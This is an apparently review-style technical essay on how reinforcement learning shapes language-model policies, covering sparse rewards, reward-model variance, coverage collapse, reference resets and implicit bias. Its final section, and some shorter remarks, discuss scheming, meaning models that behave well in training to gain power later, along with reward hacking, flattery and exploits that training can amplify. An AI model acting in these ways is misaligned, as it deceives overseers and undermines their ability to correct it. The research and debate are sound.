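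The pretraining data contained no shortcuts that combine several rules in one step, and the reward checked only the format and the final symbol. Early in training, successful solutions consisted mostly of single rules. Valid shortcuts became more common than single rules after about 12,500 iterations, and by the end most of the valid shortcuts the model used were ones it had found earlier. On the 32 hardest test problems, the base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Training added the ability to combine rules into shortcuts, but part of this gap comes from the length limit, because the base model might have solved some of the problems one rule at a time if it could have written longer solutions.

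The model overcame the lack of reward because it could earn rewards on easier training problems, learn shortcuts there and use them on harder problems. Sixty per cent of the training problems were easy enough to solve with single rules, and none was as hard as the 32 hardest test problems. A base model's pass@N on a problem may indicate whether training on that problem alone would work, but it is a much weaker guide to the effect of training on related problems.

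Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining. Shortcuts did not develop reliably when the pretraining data seldom contained several reductions in a row, even if the total number of reductions was the same. Pretraining had to supply short sequences that reinforcement learning could compress, as well as the individual rules.

A repeat of the main test used Qwen3-4B and logic circuits written in unfamiliar symbols. The model had to simplify circuits too long to solve step by step, which its starting version rarely managed even in 1,024 attempts. After training, it solved 57 of 160 such circuits within 16 attempts, using a valid shortcut each time. It also used one kind of shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases. This makes it unlikely that the model had simply memorised rewarded strings.

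None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning creating a behaviour without usable parts to build from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 across three model families, but its method includes teacher guidance on problems near or beyond the base model's limit. The teacher supplies some of the missing parts, and reinforcement learning consolidates them.

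Recombining existing behaviours can still produce much that is new, just as a new mathematical proof usually combines known steps. Whether a behaviour counts as new depends on how large a step one treats as already known.

### What a graded reward changes

The failures under sparse reward occur when every response in a batch scores zero, which depends on the particular reward, prompts and number of rollouts. Partial credit, easier related problems and a longer run can each supply the missing signal, so a plateau in a short run with sparse reward doesn't show the limit of what reinforcement learning can teach a model. The experiments here are also small by current standards, with models of at most 32 billion parameters.

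RLHF is closer to the dense-reward experiments because reward models give graded scores. But Clay and colleagues based their reward on the known answer, while a reward model learns only from human preferences. If the people comparing responses overlooked the duplicate pair in the AIME problem, a clear solution ending in 118 could score as well as one ending in 117, and training would not favour either one. None of the experiments in this section used a reward model trained on human comparisons, so they do not test how far such a reward extends what a base model can do.

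The same mechanisms apply to unwanted behaviour. A base model may be able to flatter, leave out an inconvenient fact and sound certain, yet almost never do all three in one answer. If each raises the score a little, training can combine them. As Gemma's success on the BoxNet question shows, finding no such answers in a thousand samples from the base model would be poor evidence that training won't make them common.

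## Why learning can stall although reward is still available

Training can make an excellent response rarer while the average reward rises, even if the base model gives that response quite often. This happens because of how policy gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, change probabilities.

### The update for a softmax policy

A language model computes a number called a logit for each option. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The simplest case is a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable logit $z_y$ for every complete response $y$:

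$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raising $z_y$ by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))\,\delta$ to the probability of $y$ and takes $\pi(y)\pi(j)\,\delta$ from every other response $j$. The average reward $\bar r$ therefore changes by $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)\,\delta$. The basic policy gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, moves each logit in proportion to this effect:

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

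Here $t$ is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Learning slows down if either $\pi(y)$ or $r(y)-\bar r$ is close to zero. When $\pi(y)$ is tiny, the logit of $y$ hardly moves however good the response is, and in a real run the policy rarely samples it. When all the likely responses score about the same, $r(y)-\bar r$ is close to zero for each of them.

A response can also lose probability while its logit rises, because probabilities must add up to 1 and other logits may rise faster. Suppose a prompt has an excellent response with probability 0.001 and reward 1, a good response with probability 0.9 and reward 0.9, and a worthless response with probability 0.099 and reward 0. The average reward is $0.001\times1+0.9\times0.9+0.099\times0=0.811$.

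| | Excellent | Good | Worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.099 |
| Reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reward minus average | 0.189 | 0.089 | −0.811 |
| Speed of the logit | 0.000189 | 0.0801 | −0.080289 |
| Relative change in probability per unit of time | −0.064 | +0.016 | −0.144 |

The last row is each response's logit speed minus the probability-weighted average logit speed, which is $0.001\times0.000189+0.9\times0.0801-0.099\times0.080289=0.0641$. For the excellent response, $0.000189-0.0641$ is about −0.064, so its probability shrinks at a rate of 6.4% per unit of time while the average reward grows by about 0.013 per unit. The good response's logit rises over 400 times as fast as the excellent one's, almost entirely because the policy produces the good response 900 times as often.

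Under these equations, the average reward reaches 0.89 after about 50 units of time, when the probability of the excellent response has fallen to one in 3,000. That probability keeps falling to about one in 120,000, and the excellent response becomes the most likely one only after roughly 1.3 million units. This would have taken about 5,000 units if the worthless response's initial 9.9% had gone to the good response instead. Most of the delay therefore comes from the worthless response, which the policy quickly learns to avoid. As it does so, the good response takes up the freed probability and crowds out the excellent one.

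These figures assume exact gradients, as if the algorithm could sample every response in its correct proportion at each step. They also ignore shared weights, through which learning about one response can help or hurt another. The same dynamics would suppress a false response that the reward model wrongly scores highest.

### When responses all score alike

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the gradient for a prompt is close to zero when the model's responses all get nearly the same reward. The size of the gradient is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3, so a thousandfold drop in the standard deviation lowers this bound a hundredfold. The constant depends on the length of the response and on how strongly the weights affect the logits. The bound does not depend on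 the average reward, so learning can stall at a poor score as easily as at a good one.

"Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models" reports experiments on seven text-generation datasets with the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, the model's outputs for many prompts all received nearly the same low reward. In NarrativeQA, for instance, the task is to answer a question about a passage, but the pretrained model often continued the passage instead, and these continuations all scored about equally badly. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards for such prompts much less than for other prompts. Supervised training, which imitates correct answers, affected both groups more evenly.

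Poor exploration could have explained this result, so Razin and colleagues ran a second experiment with image and text classifiers that had few enough labels to compute the exact gradient by scoring every one. They trained each classifier to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a single label. When that label was not one of the labels from the initial training, reinforcement learning made little progress in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients. Supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward.

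For a simple linear model, the time reinforcement learning needs provably grows at least as fast as one over the square of the reward's standard deviation, while the time supervised training needs grows only with the logarithm of one over the standard deviation. At a standard deviation of 0.002, these two quantities are 250,000 and about 6, ignoring constants.

On the three affected datasets, a higher learning rate, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for varied output did not help, but a short period of supervised training did. On NarrativeQA, supervised training on 1% of the inputs, for 40% of the usual steps, was enough for reinforcement learning to achieve 96% of the reward it did after full supervised training. The demonstrations made some better responses likely enough for reinforcement learning to increase the reward further. InstructGPT's first training stage, imitating responses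 written by contractors, may have had the same benefit.

The rewards in these experiments came from standard text-quality metrics or learned classifiers, not human comparisons, but the theorem covers any bounded reward. Razin and colleagues expect the problem to arise when developers try to reverse an existing behaviour, which matters for safety. If a model flatters the user in nearly every response, and these responses all score about the same, training will do little to make it more candid.

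With automatically checked answers, the reward varies most when the model succeeds half the time. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability that all $G$ answers to a prompt receive the same mark, where $p$ is the model's success rate:

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

If the model samples 16 answers per group and each has a 1% chance of success, all the answers in a group get the same reward 85% of the time, so the model learns nothing from most groups. At a 50% success rate, this happens in about one in 33,000 groups.

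*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates how the size of a GRPO update depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers in a group. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the size is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is 0.24 for one correct answer in 16 and 0.5 for eight. Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, these values would be 0.06 and 0.25, so the division gives hard prompts more relative weight. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all answers receive the same mark.

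Keeping groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails can hinder learning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems on which a small Qwen model got either all 512 attempts right or all 512 wrong. During training on these problems, the KL penalty dominated the updates, so training mainly kept the model close to its reference policy.

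Other algorithms give even more weight to hard prompts. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found at least one correct answer for a larger share of its training prompts than GRPO did, on both mazes and school-level word problems. It also kept improving after simpler methods had stalled.

Very small differences between a learned reward model's scores produce very small gradients under plain policy gradient. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards within each group would magnify these differences, but it would magnify the reward model's errors just as much.

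### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two responses correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can still make training extremely slow. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the gradient also depends on how far apart they are. If a reward model ranks all the likely responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, the policy gradient is small and the policy improves slowly.

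"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" (Razin et al., 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the reward to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold raises this lower bound tenfold. For tabular policies, the paper also constructs pairs of reward models in which one ranks every pair of responses correctly but makes training arbitrarily slow, while the other ranks almost every pair wrongly but makes training fast. Training is fast with the inaccurate model because it scores one truly good response far above all the others.

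Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem. It only picks the response that scores highest, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the comparisons involved Pythia's own responses. They made a sixth by compressing the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. They then put all the rewards on a common scale. The table shows three of the five trained models alongside the compressed and true rewards.

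| Reward used for training | Variance over Pythia's responses | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

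Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could turn into losses through reward hacking. A high-variance reward model can therefore give better results in a short run but worse results in a long one.

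Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward after one pass. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the true reward best, with a correlation of 0.94. Six models are few for such estimates, and Razin and colleagues built one specifically to have low variance. They note that the relation between accuracy and improvement can differ for other sets of reward models.

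Variance also depends on which language model is being trained. A reward model that scores one response far above the rest can quickly improve a policy that sometimes gives this response, but it is almost useless for a policy that practically never does. In a second experiment with four public reward models, which one raised the true reward most depended on the language model. The reward model with the lowest score on a standard accuracy benchmark produced the highest variance for every language model. Training with it raised the scores it assigned more than training with the others raised theirs, but the true reward didn't rise correspondingly because the reward model was inaccurate.

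Large gaps between reward scores speed up learning whether or not the scores are right. If a reward model gives a large bonus for flattery and only a small one for factual accuracy, a short training run may teach mostly flattery.

### Coverage collapse

One remedy for losing rare responses is to draw more samples. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, analysed a single update on tokens that are either correct or incorrect. When the rewards in a batch are positive on balance, the update lowers the probability of tokens the policy did not sample, including correct ones. More rollouts leave fewer tokens unsampled.

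They then continued training the second version of the ProRL model, which had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt. With 512 rollouts, its performance on mathematics improved again, while further training with 16 eventually lowered it. They conclude that some apparent limits of RLVR come from the algorithm's design, such as using too few rollouts.

More rollouts bring the estimated gradient closer to the exact one, but in the three-response example even the exact gradient made the best response rarer. *BroRL* reports a simulation in which every correct token gained probability when the number of rollouts was large enough. That simulation used the AdamW optimiser, which offsets much of the disadvantage of rare tokens by adjusting the step size for each logit separately.

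Huang and colleagues prove that exact gradients can fail badly even when the base model gives the best response often. They call the failure coverage collapse. Their theorem concerns a single prompt and a tabular policy. For any target error $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, they construct a task with the following responses:

| Response | Reward | Probability under the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
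| Runner-up | $1-3\varepsilon$ | 1/3 |
| About $1/\varepsilon$ worthless responses | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The base model needs only six samples on average to produce the best response. Yet for REINFORCE to come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward and stay there, the number of steps $T$ must satisfy

$$T\ \ge\ \frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, at most 1/5. This holds with a KL penalty of any strength towards the base model, and also without one. At the highest permitted learning rate, the minimum is about 680 steps for $\varepsilon=0.001$ and about 57 billion for $\varepsilon=0.0001$. Without a KL penalty, a stronger bound applies, which already exceeds $10^{25}$ steps at $\varepsilon=0.001$.

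The slowdown has two phases. At first, both good responses score far above average, but the runner-up's logit rises about twice as fast because it is twice as likely. Each worthless response is so rare that its logit hardly falls, so the good responses must displace the worthless ones mainly by raising their own logits. As they do, the runner-up becomes far more likely than the best response. The average reward rises at every step, but at $\varepsilon=0.0001$ the best response's probability falls from one in six to less than one in ten billion.

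In the second phase, the policy almost always gives the runner-up. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, it must make the best response at least as likely as the runner-up, but the best response's logit moves extremely slowly because its probability is so small. The average reward therefore barely changes, and the run appears to have converged.

A strong KL penalty towards the base model could prevent this, because the base model often gives the best response, but it would also keep the policy giving worthless responses. Reaching a final error of $\varepsilon$ requires a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of at most about $2.2\varepsilon$, or 0.0022 for an error of 0.001. A penalty that weak does not noticeably raise the probability of the best response until that response has almost disappeared.

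Earlier theory had not ruled out such a collapse. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proved that after $t$ steps, the shortfall in reward is at most $5/(t\,c^2)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best response has had during training. If $c$ stayed at 1/6, the shortfall would be at most 0.001 after 180,000 steps, but the guarantee is practically useless if $c$ falls to one in ten billion. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) showed that training can take exponentially long in tasks with many successive decisions. Huang and colleagues' example involves only one decision, and its base model starts with good coverage.

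The theorem describes a worst case in which little reward is at stake. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, a policy that always gives the runner-up loses only 0.003 points out of 1. The loss matters if those last points separate a correct proof from a nearly correct one, or if the scores understate how much people care about the difference. The theorem also doesn't show how often real language models have this problem, since their responses share weights and engineers use more elaborate algorithms. Huang and colleagues still expect the collapse to persist in practice because their example is so simple.

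### Resetting the reference policy

Huang and colleagues analyse the remedy of repeatedly resetting the reference policy to the latest trained policy, as the ProRL runs did. Each stage then has a strong KL penalty and is meant to improve only modestly on the previous one. The penalty keeps the policy in a region where the gradient remains useful, and the resets let the small improvements add up.

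The formula for the optimal policy shows how they add up. If training solves each stage exactly, then $k$ stages with penalty $\beta$ produce the policy

$$\pi_k(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(k\,r(y)/\beta\big)$$

which is the optimum of a single run with penalty $\beta/k$. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, one stage raises the excellent response only from 0.1% to 0.12%. After 68 stages, it is as likely as the good response, and after 114 it makes up 99% of responses. It never becomes rarer from one stage to the next. By contrast, plain policy gradient makes it more than a hundred times rarer before it recovers.

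Real training only approximates each stage. Huang and colleagues prove that if the approximation is close enough, the final shortfall in reward after $T$ stages is at most $\beta\log(2C)/T$, where $C$ is the average number of samples the base model needs to produce a best response. With $C=6$, $\beta=1$ and 100 stages, that is about 0.025. The proof also guarantees that on most prompts (at least 79% for 100 stages), the policy always gives the best responses at least half as often as the base model did.

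For a simplified version of PPO with resets and a network that trains only a linear layer on fixed features, the bound on total gradient steps grows in proportion to $C/\varepsilon^3$, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant for the scale of the features and rewards. Halving the error therefore raises the bound about eightfold. On the task that causes coverage collapse, the number of steps that REINFORCE needs grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The base model, rewards and network are the same in both cases, so the algorithm causes this limit. A larger compute budget would eventually overcome it, but changing the algorithm takes far less compute.

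A small simulation with exact gradients supports the same conclusion, though the difference was smaller. REINFORCE with a fixed reference policy took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. The method with resets, which used a KL penalty about 30 times as strong, took 2,911 steps when it replaced the reference every 100 steps and 520 when it replaced it every 10.

Resetting even more often doesn't necessarily help. The KL penalty has no gradient at the reference policy, so resetting after every step would reduce the method to plain policy gradient. Huang and colleagues note that many real runs take only one to four gradient steps per batch and use a weak penalty or none, whereas their theory requires solving each stage fairly accurately. They also note that online versions of DPO, which sample new responses during training but keep the original reference policy, are prone to the same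 collapse.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes another run with resets. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on automatically checked tasks for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference policy every 400 steps. The model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the KL coefficient was only 0.001, so the run did not test the strong penalty that the theory relies on.

In RLHF, each reset also loosens the KL penalty's limit on responses that the reward model overrates. If the excellent response in the example were instead an exploit that the base model produced once in a thousand attempts, 114 well-solved stages would raise it to 99% of the policy's output.

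## Which of several equally rewarded policies training selects

A training run that earned the highest possible reward on every training prompt could still end with any of a huge number of policies. The set of training prompts is finite, and policies that earn the same reward on it can behave differently on other prompts. Researchers call this problem underdetermination, and it is separate from falling short of the maximum reward. More compute can bring a run closer to that maximum, but the reward does not distinguish between policies that reach it.

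In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger uses an example from the video game CoinRun. Researchers trained an agent to collect a gold coin that always lay at the edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right rather than to seek the coin. Both policies earn full reward on those levels, however long training lasts. They would earn different rewards if the training data changed, for example to include levels with the coin somewhere else.

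When several policies earn equal reward, training tends to reach some of them rather than others. This tendency is called the algorithm's implicit bias. Hubinger describes an image classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape fit the training images equally well, but swapping the colours shows that the classifier learned to sort by colour every time.

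### Two correct answers to one prompt

Suppose a base model solves an equation by factoring 60% of the time, uses the quadratic formula 30% of the time and gets the answer wrong the other 10%. A checker gives both correct methods a reward of 1. The KL-penalised optimum preserves the relative frequencies of responses with equal rewards, so factoring stays twice as common as the formula. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, their probabilities approach 2/3 and 1/3.

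Without a penalty, every mixture of the two methods earns full reward, and the outcome depends on the algorithm. At the start the average reward is 0.9, so each correct method scores 0.1 above average and a wrong answer scores 0.9 below. Exact policy gradient multiplies these differences by the probabilities, which gives logit changes of +0.06 for factoring, +0.03 for the formula and −0.09 for wrong answers at a step size of 1. Repeating the calculation gives:

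| Steps | Factoring | Formula | Wrong answer | Factoring divided by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 61.4% | 29.8% | 8.8% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 62.6% | 29.5% | 7.9% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 63.7% | 29.3% | 7.1% | 2.2 |
| about 23 | 73.3% | 24.4% | 2.3% | 3 |
| about 540 | 90.8% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| about 60,000 | 99.0% | 1.0% | under 0.001% | 100 |

The formula becomes rarer from the first step, although it is always right. Factoring gains faster only because the policy already uses it more. The shift toward factoring slows as wrong answers disappear, because both methods then score barely above average, but it never stops. Cheng and colleagues likewise state that without a KL penalty, a policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

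The stopping time therefore strongly affects which policy training selects. Between step 23 and step 60,000, the share of responses that use the formula falls from 25% to 1%, but accuracy rises by only about two percentage points, so engineers who monitored only accuracy would hardly notice the change.

A run with a weak penalty also drifts towards factoring at first, and the penalty pulls it back later. In this example, halving the remaining deviation from the final 2:1 ratio takes about $1.6/\beta$ steps once the run is close to it, or 16 steps at $\beta=0.1$ and 1,600 at $\beta=0.001$. A short run with a weak penalty can therefore end with a ratio quite different from the ratio its objective favours.

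Exact ties are common when a checker awards 0 or 1, but rare with a reward model. At $\beta=0.1$, a score difference of 0.01 between two responses changes the ratio of their probabilities by about 10% at the optimum, and a difference of 0.5 changes it by a factor of nearly 150. The base model's relative probabilities therefore persist in RLHF mainly between responses that the reward model scores almost equally.

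### Staying close to the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning stays close to its starting model even without a KL penalty. For rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that an idealised form of policy gradient ends with the perfect policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. For the equation, that policy has probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, which seems to contradict the drift towards factoring.

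The two results differ because the theorem assumes much larger updates. In the theorem, each round discards the wrong answers from the current policy's output and then finds the policy that best matches what is left. On the equation, the first round reaches 2/3 and 1/3, and later rounds change nothing. An ordinary policy gradient step moves in the same direction, but only a little of the way before the algorithm recalculates the target. The theorem covers such incomplete rounds only if their errors have a finite sum. In the example, the error at each step is roughly the remaining probability of a wrong answer. This shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps, which is too slow for the sum to be finite.

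Shenfeld and colleagues add that the set of policies a neural network can represent generally lacks the geometry the proof requires, so real training may not converge exactly to the closest solution.

Their broader claim holds despite the drift. The policy with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 has a KL divergence of 0.11 from the base model, compared with 0.51 for a policy that always factors and 1.20 for one that always uses the formula. Supervised training on worked examples that all use the formula would move the model toward the last of these policies, so reinforcement learning would end up closer to the base model even after drifting all the way to factoring.

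To test this on language models, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They compared supervised training with GRPO, using a correct-or-incorrect reward and no KL penalty, across dozens of settings. As GRPO improved performance on the new task, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised training achieved similar gains only with a drop in those scores, which was sharpest for mathematics. The same pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter robot model that learned to pick up a can.

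Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning learns from the model's own responses and lowers the probability of wrong ones. Either difference could explain why it stays closer to the base model. On the science questions, a version that only reinforced correct responses from the current policy stayed about as close to the base model as GRPO did. A method that learned from fixed examples of both right and wrong answers moved further away, much as supervised training did. Sampling from the current policy therefore seems to cause the bias toward nearby policies.

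A smaller experiment shows that reinforcement learning doesn't find the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting network. A small network was given images of handwritten digits and had to output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a 4. The task was simple enough for Shenfeld and colleagues to calculate the closest such policy. Supervised training on labels drawn from that policy caused less forgetting of an earlier task than reinforcement learning did. Across all methods here, the KL divergence from the starting network explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models.

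All these tasks had automatic checks, and Shenfeld and colleagues say the behaviour of frontier-scale models remains unknown. If training with a reward model also kept the policy close to the base model, it would preserve the base model's useful knowledge, but also any bad habit that doesn't affect the score. For example, if a base model often sounds more certain than it should and raters don't penalize it, training would do little to correct this.

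### From training prompts to new ones

The theorem that Cheng and colleagues prove shows how preferences between strategies can carry over to prompts outside the training set. In their simplified model, the policy picks a strategy $z$ from a fixed list and then writes an answer. Each prompt $x$ has a list of numerical features $\phi(x)$, and a strategy's logit is a weighted sum of those features. Training changes the weights but leaves the features frozen. The effect of training prompt $x_i$ on a new prompt $x'$ then depends on their overlap:

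$$c_i=\frac{\langle\phi(x'),\phi(x_i)\rangle}{\|\phi(x_i)\|^2}$$

The overlap is 1 for identical prompts and 0 for prompts with unrelated features. A strategy's total support $s_z$ is the sum of the overlaps for all training prompts on which it works. If valid strategies always lead to correct answers, training with penalty $\beta$ converges to

$$\pi(z\mid x')\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(z\mid x')\,\exp(s_z/\beta)$$

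As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the strategies with the most support keep any probability. They keep the relative probabilities that the base model gave them on the new prompt.

Suppose either factoring or the formula solves one training problem, and either the formula or trial and error solves another. A new problem overlaps with the first by 0.5 and with the second by 0.2.

| | Factoring | Formula | Trial and error |
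|---|---|---|---|
| Total support | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Base probability on the new problem | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After training at β = 0.1 | 21.3% | 78.6% | 0.2% |
| As β approaches zero | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If the new problem needs trial and error, training at $\beta=0.1$ lowers the success rate from 10% to 0.2%, even though the policy now solves both training problems. With only the first training problem, factoring and the formula would earn the same reward, so training would not change their 2:1 ratio.

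In the same model, supervised training supports only the strategies that appear in the demonstrations, so a correct strategy that the teacher did not use can disappear. Reinforcement learning supports every strategy that works on the training prompts, including ones absent from the demonstrations.

The theorem assumes exact gradients, very small steps and training prompts with unrelated features, though Cheng and colleagues say the analysis extends to features that are only linearly independent. It also assumes that the features are frozen, which is its most important departure from real training. A real network changes how it represents prompts as it learns, so the overlaps can change during training, and nobody can determine them from the base model in advance.

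Their experiments fit the theory loosely. Training on identical mathematics problems moved Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics, as expected if the outcome depends on the base model's preferences as well as the data. The trained Qwen model also used a narrower range of solution routes. On one programming question, the base model's 16 responses used three routes, while all 16 of the trained model's responses used binary search. This narrowing could come from the drift in the equation example or from some routes succeeding more often.

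### Policies that are optimal for a simple reward

RLHF may also narrow the choice of policy before reinforcement learning begins, when it fits a reward model. DPO skips this stage and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, but the two-stage method usually works better. This is puzzling, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons that produced it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that, under certain idealised conditions, both methods have the same solutions if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

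The paper then tests the two approaches on summarisation with Pythia models, using the same human comparisons and DPO loss for both. In the online version, a policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o judged how often the trained models' summaries beat summaries written by people.

| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
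|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Two passes of DPO on human comparisons | 52.2% | not given |
| Online DPO, from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The online version performed better without any additional human data. The number of gradient steps doesn't explain the difference, because a second pass of ordinary DPO used as many steps as online DPO started from the DPO model but gained much less.

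*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* favours the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple reward can be learnt from fairly few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Suppose a policy summarises well but rambles when a post mentions boats. If no comparison involves boats, this policy fits the data perfectly. But a reward that favours rambling about boats and accuracy about everything else is more complicated than one that always favours accuracy, so the two-stage method is less likely to select this policy.

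The evidence for this explanation is partly a process of elimination, since the paper argues against several others and keeps the one with the least evidence against it. The explanation also fits the task that Shi and colleagues constructed, in which a reward model needed far fewer comparisons than DPO. The paper's experiments use small models, and another language model judged the summaries. A finite run only approaches a policy that is optimal for its reward model, so the restriction is looser in practice than in the argument. A simple reward can also be wrong, since "longer summaries are better" is simpler than almost any accurate description of a good summary.

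### Counting deceptive policies

The most heated dispute about equally rewarded policies concerns models that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls this scheming, and others call it deceptive alignment. A schemer that behaves well throughout training earns the same reward as a model with good intentions. Many people who expect schemers rely on a counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives its general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, then an X is much more likely, unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

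Hubinger's version compares three people who follow the Bible perfectly. Christ wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to find out what the Bible requires and do it. Blaise Pascal has interests of his own and obeys to avoid hell. Hubinger assumes training so thorough that models of all three kinds understand what their trainers want and do it. There is essentially one Christ-like model, a modest number of Luther-like models, and far more Pascal-like models, because a Pascal-like model can care about almost anything.

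Besides the counting argument, Hubinger argues that if the outcome depends on the route training takes, extending a model's crude early goals into the distant future is a small change that immediately improves its performance, because the model then has a reason to work out what the trainers want and do it. But a schemer has to do this reasoning each time it acts, so a bias towards fast algorithms would make training less likely to select one.

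Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use baseline methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. In the strict version of Carlsmith's counting argument, schemers outnumber other well-behaved models, so we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a hazier version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith concedes that this version is "not especially principled".

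Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that fit those 992 answers has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions get nearly all the other problems wrong, yet the trained network generalised to new problems.

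The network's architecture allows functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers trained image classifiers to do this, and found many such networks close to the one that ordinary training produced, which classified 98.5% of new images correctly. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting the possible functions reveals little about which one training will select, and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

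Defenders of the counting argument, including Hubinger, reply that one should count settings of the network's weights, not functions. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of weights. A general rule for addition fixes 100 of them and leaves 900 free, so $2^{900}$ settings implement the rule. Memorising the training answers fixes 600 bits, and the other 400 determine what happens on new problems. There are $2^{400}$ memorising functions and one general rule, but the rule has $2^{500}$ times as many settings as all the memorising functions combined. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks generalise. Byrnes adds that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, because a simpler specification leaves more bits free.

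This answer preserves the argument's form but makes its conclusion depend on quantities that nobody has measured. If describing the trainers' goal takes 80 bits and the machinery for scheming takes 30, with the schemer's own goal left free, then $2^{50}$ times as many settings produce schemers as produce well-meaning models. If the machinery takes 120 bits instead, well-meaning models have $2^{40}$ times as many settings as schemers. A pretrained language model already represents ideas such as helpfulness, so pointing to them may take few additional bits. But it was also trained on a great deal of text about deception, so the machinery for scheming may take few additional bits too.

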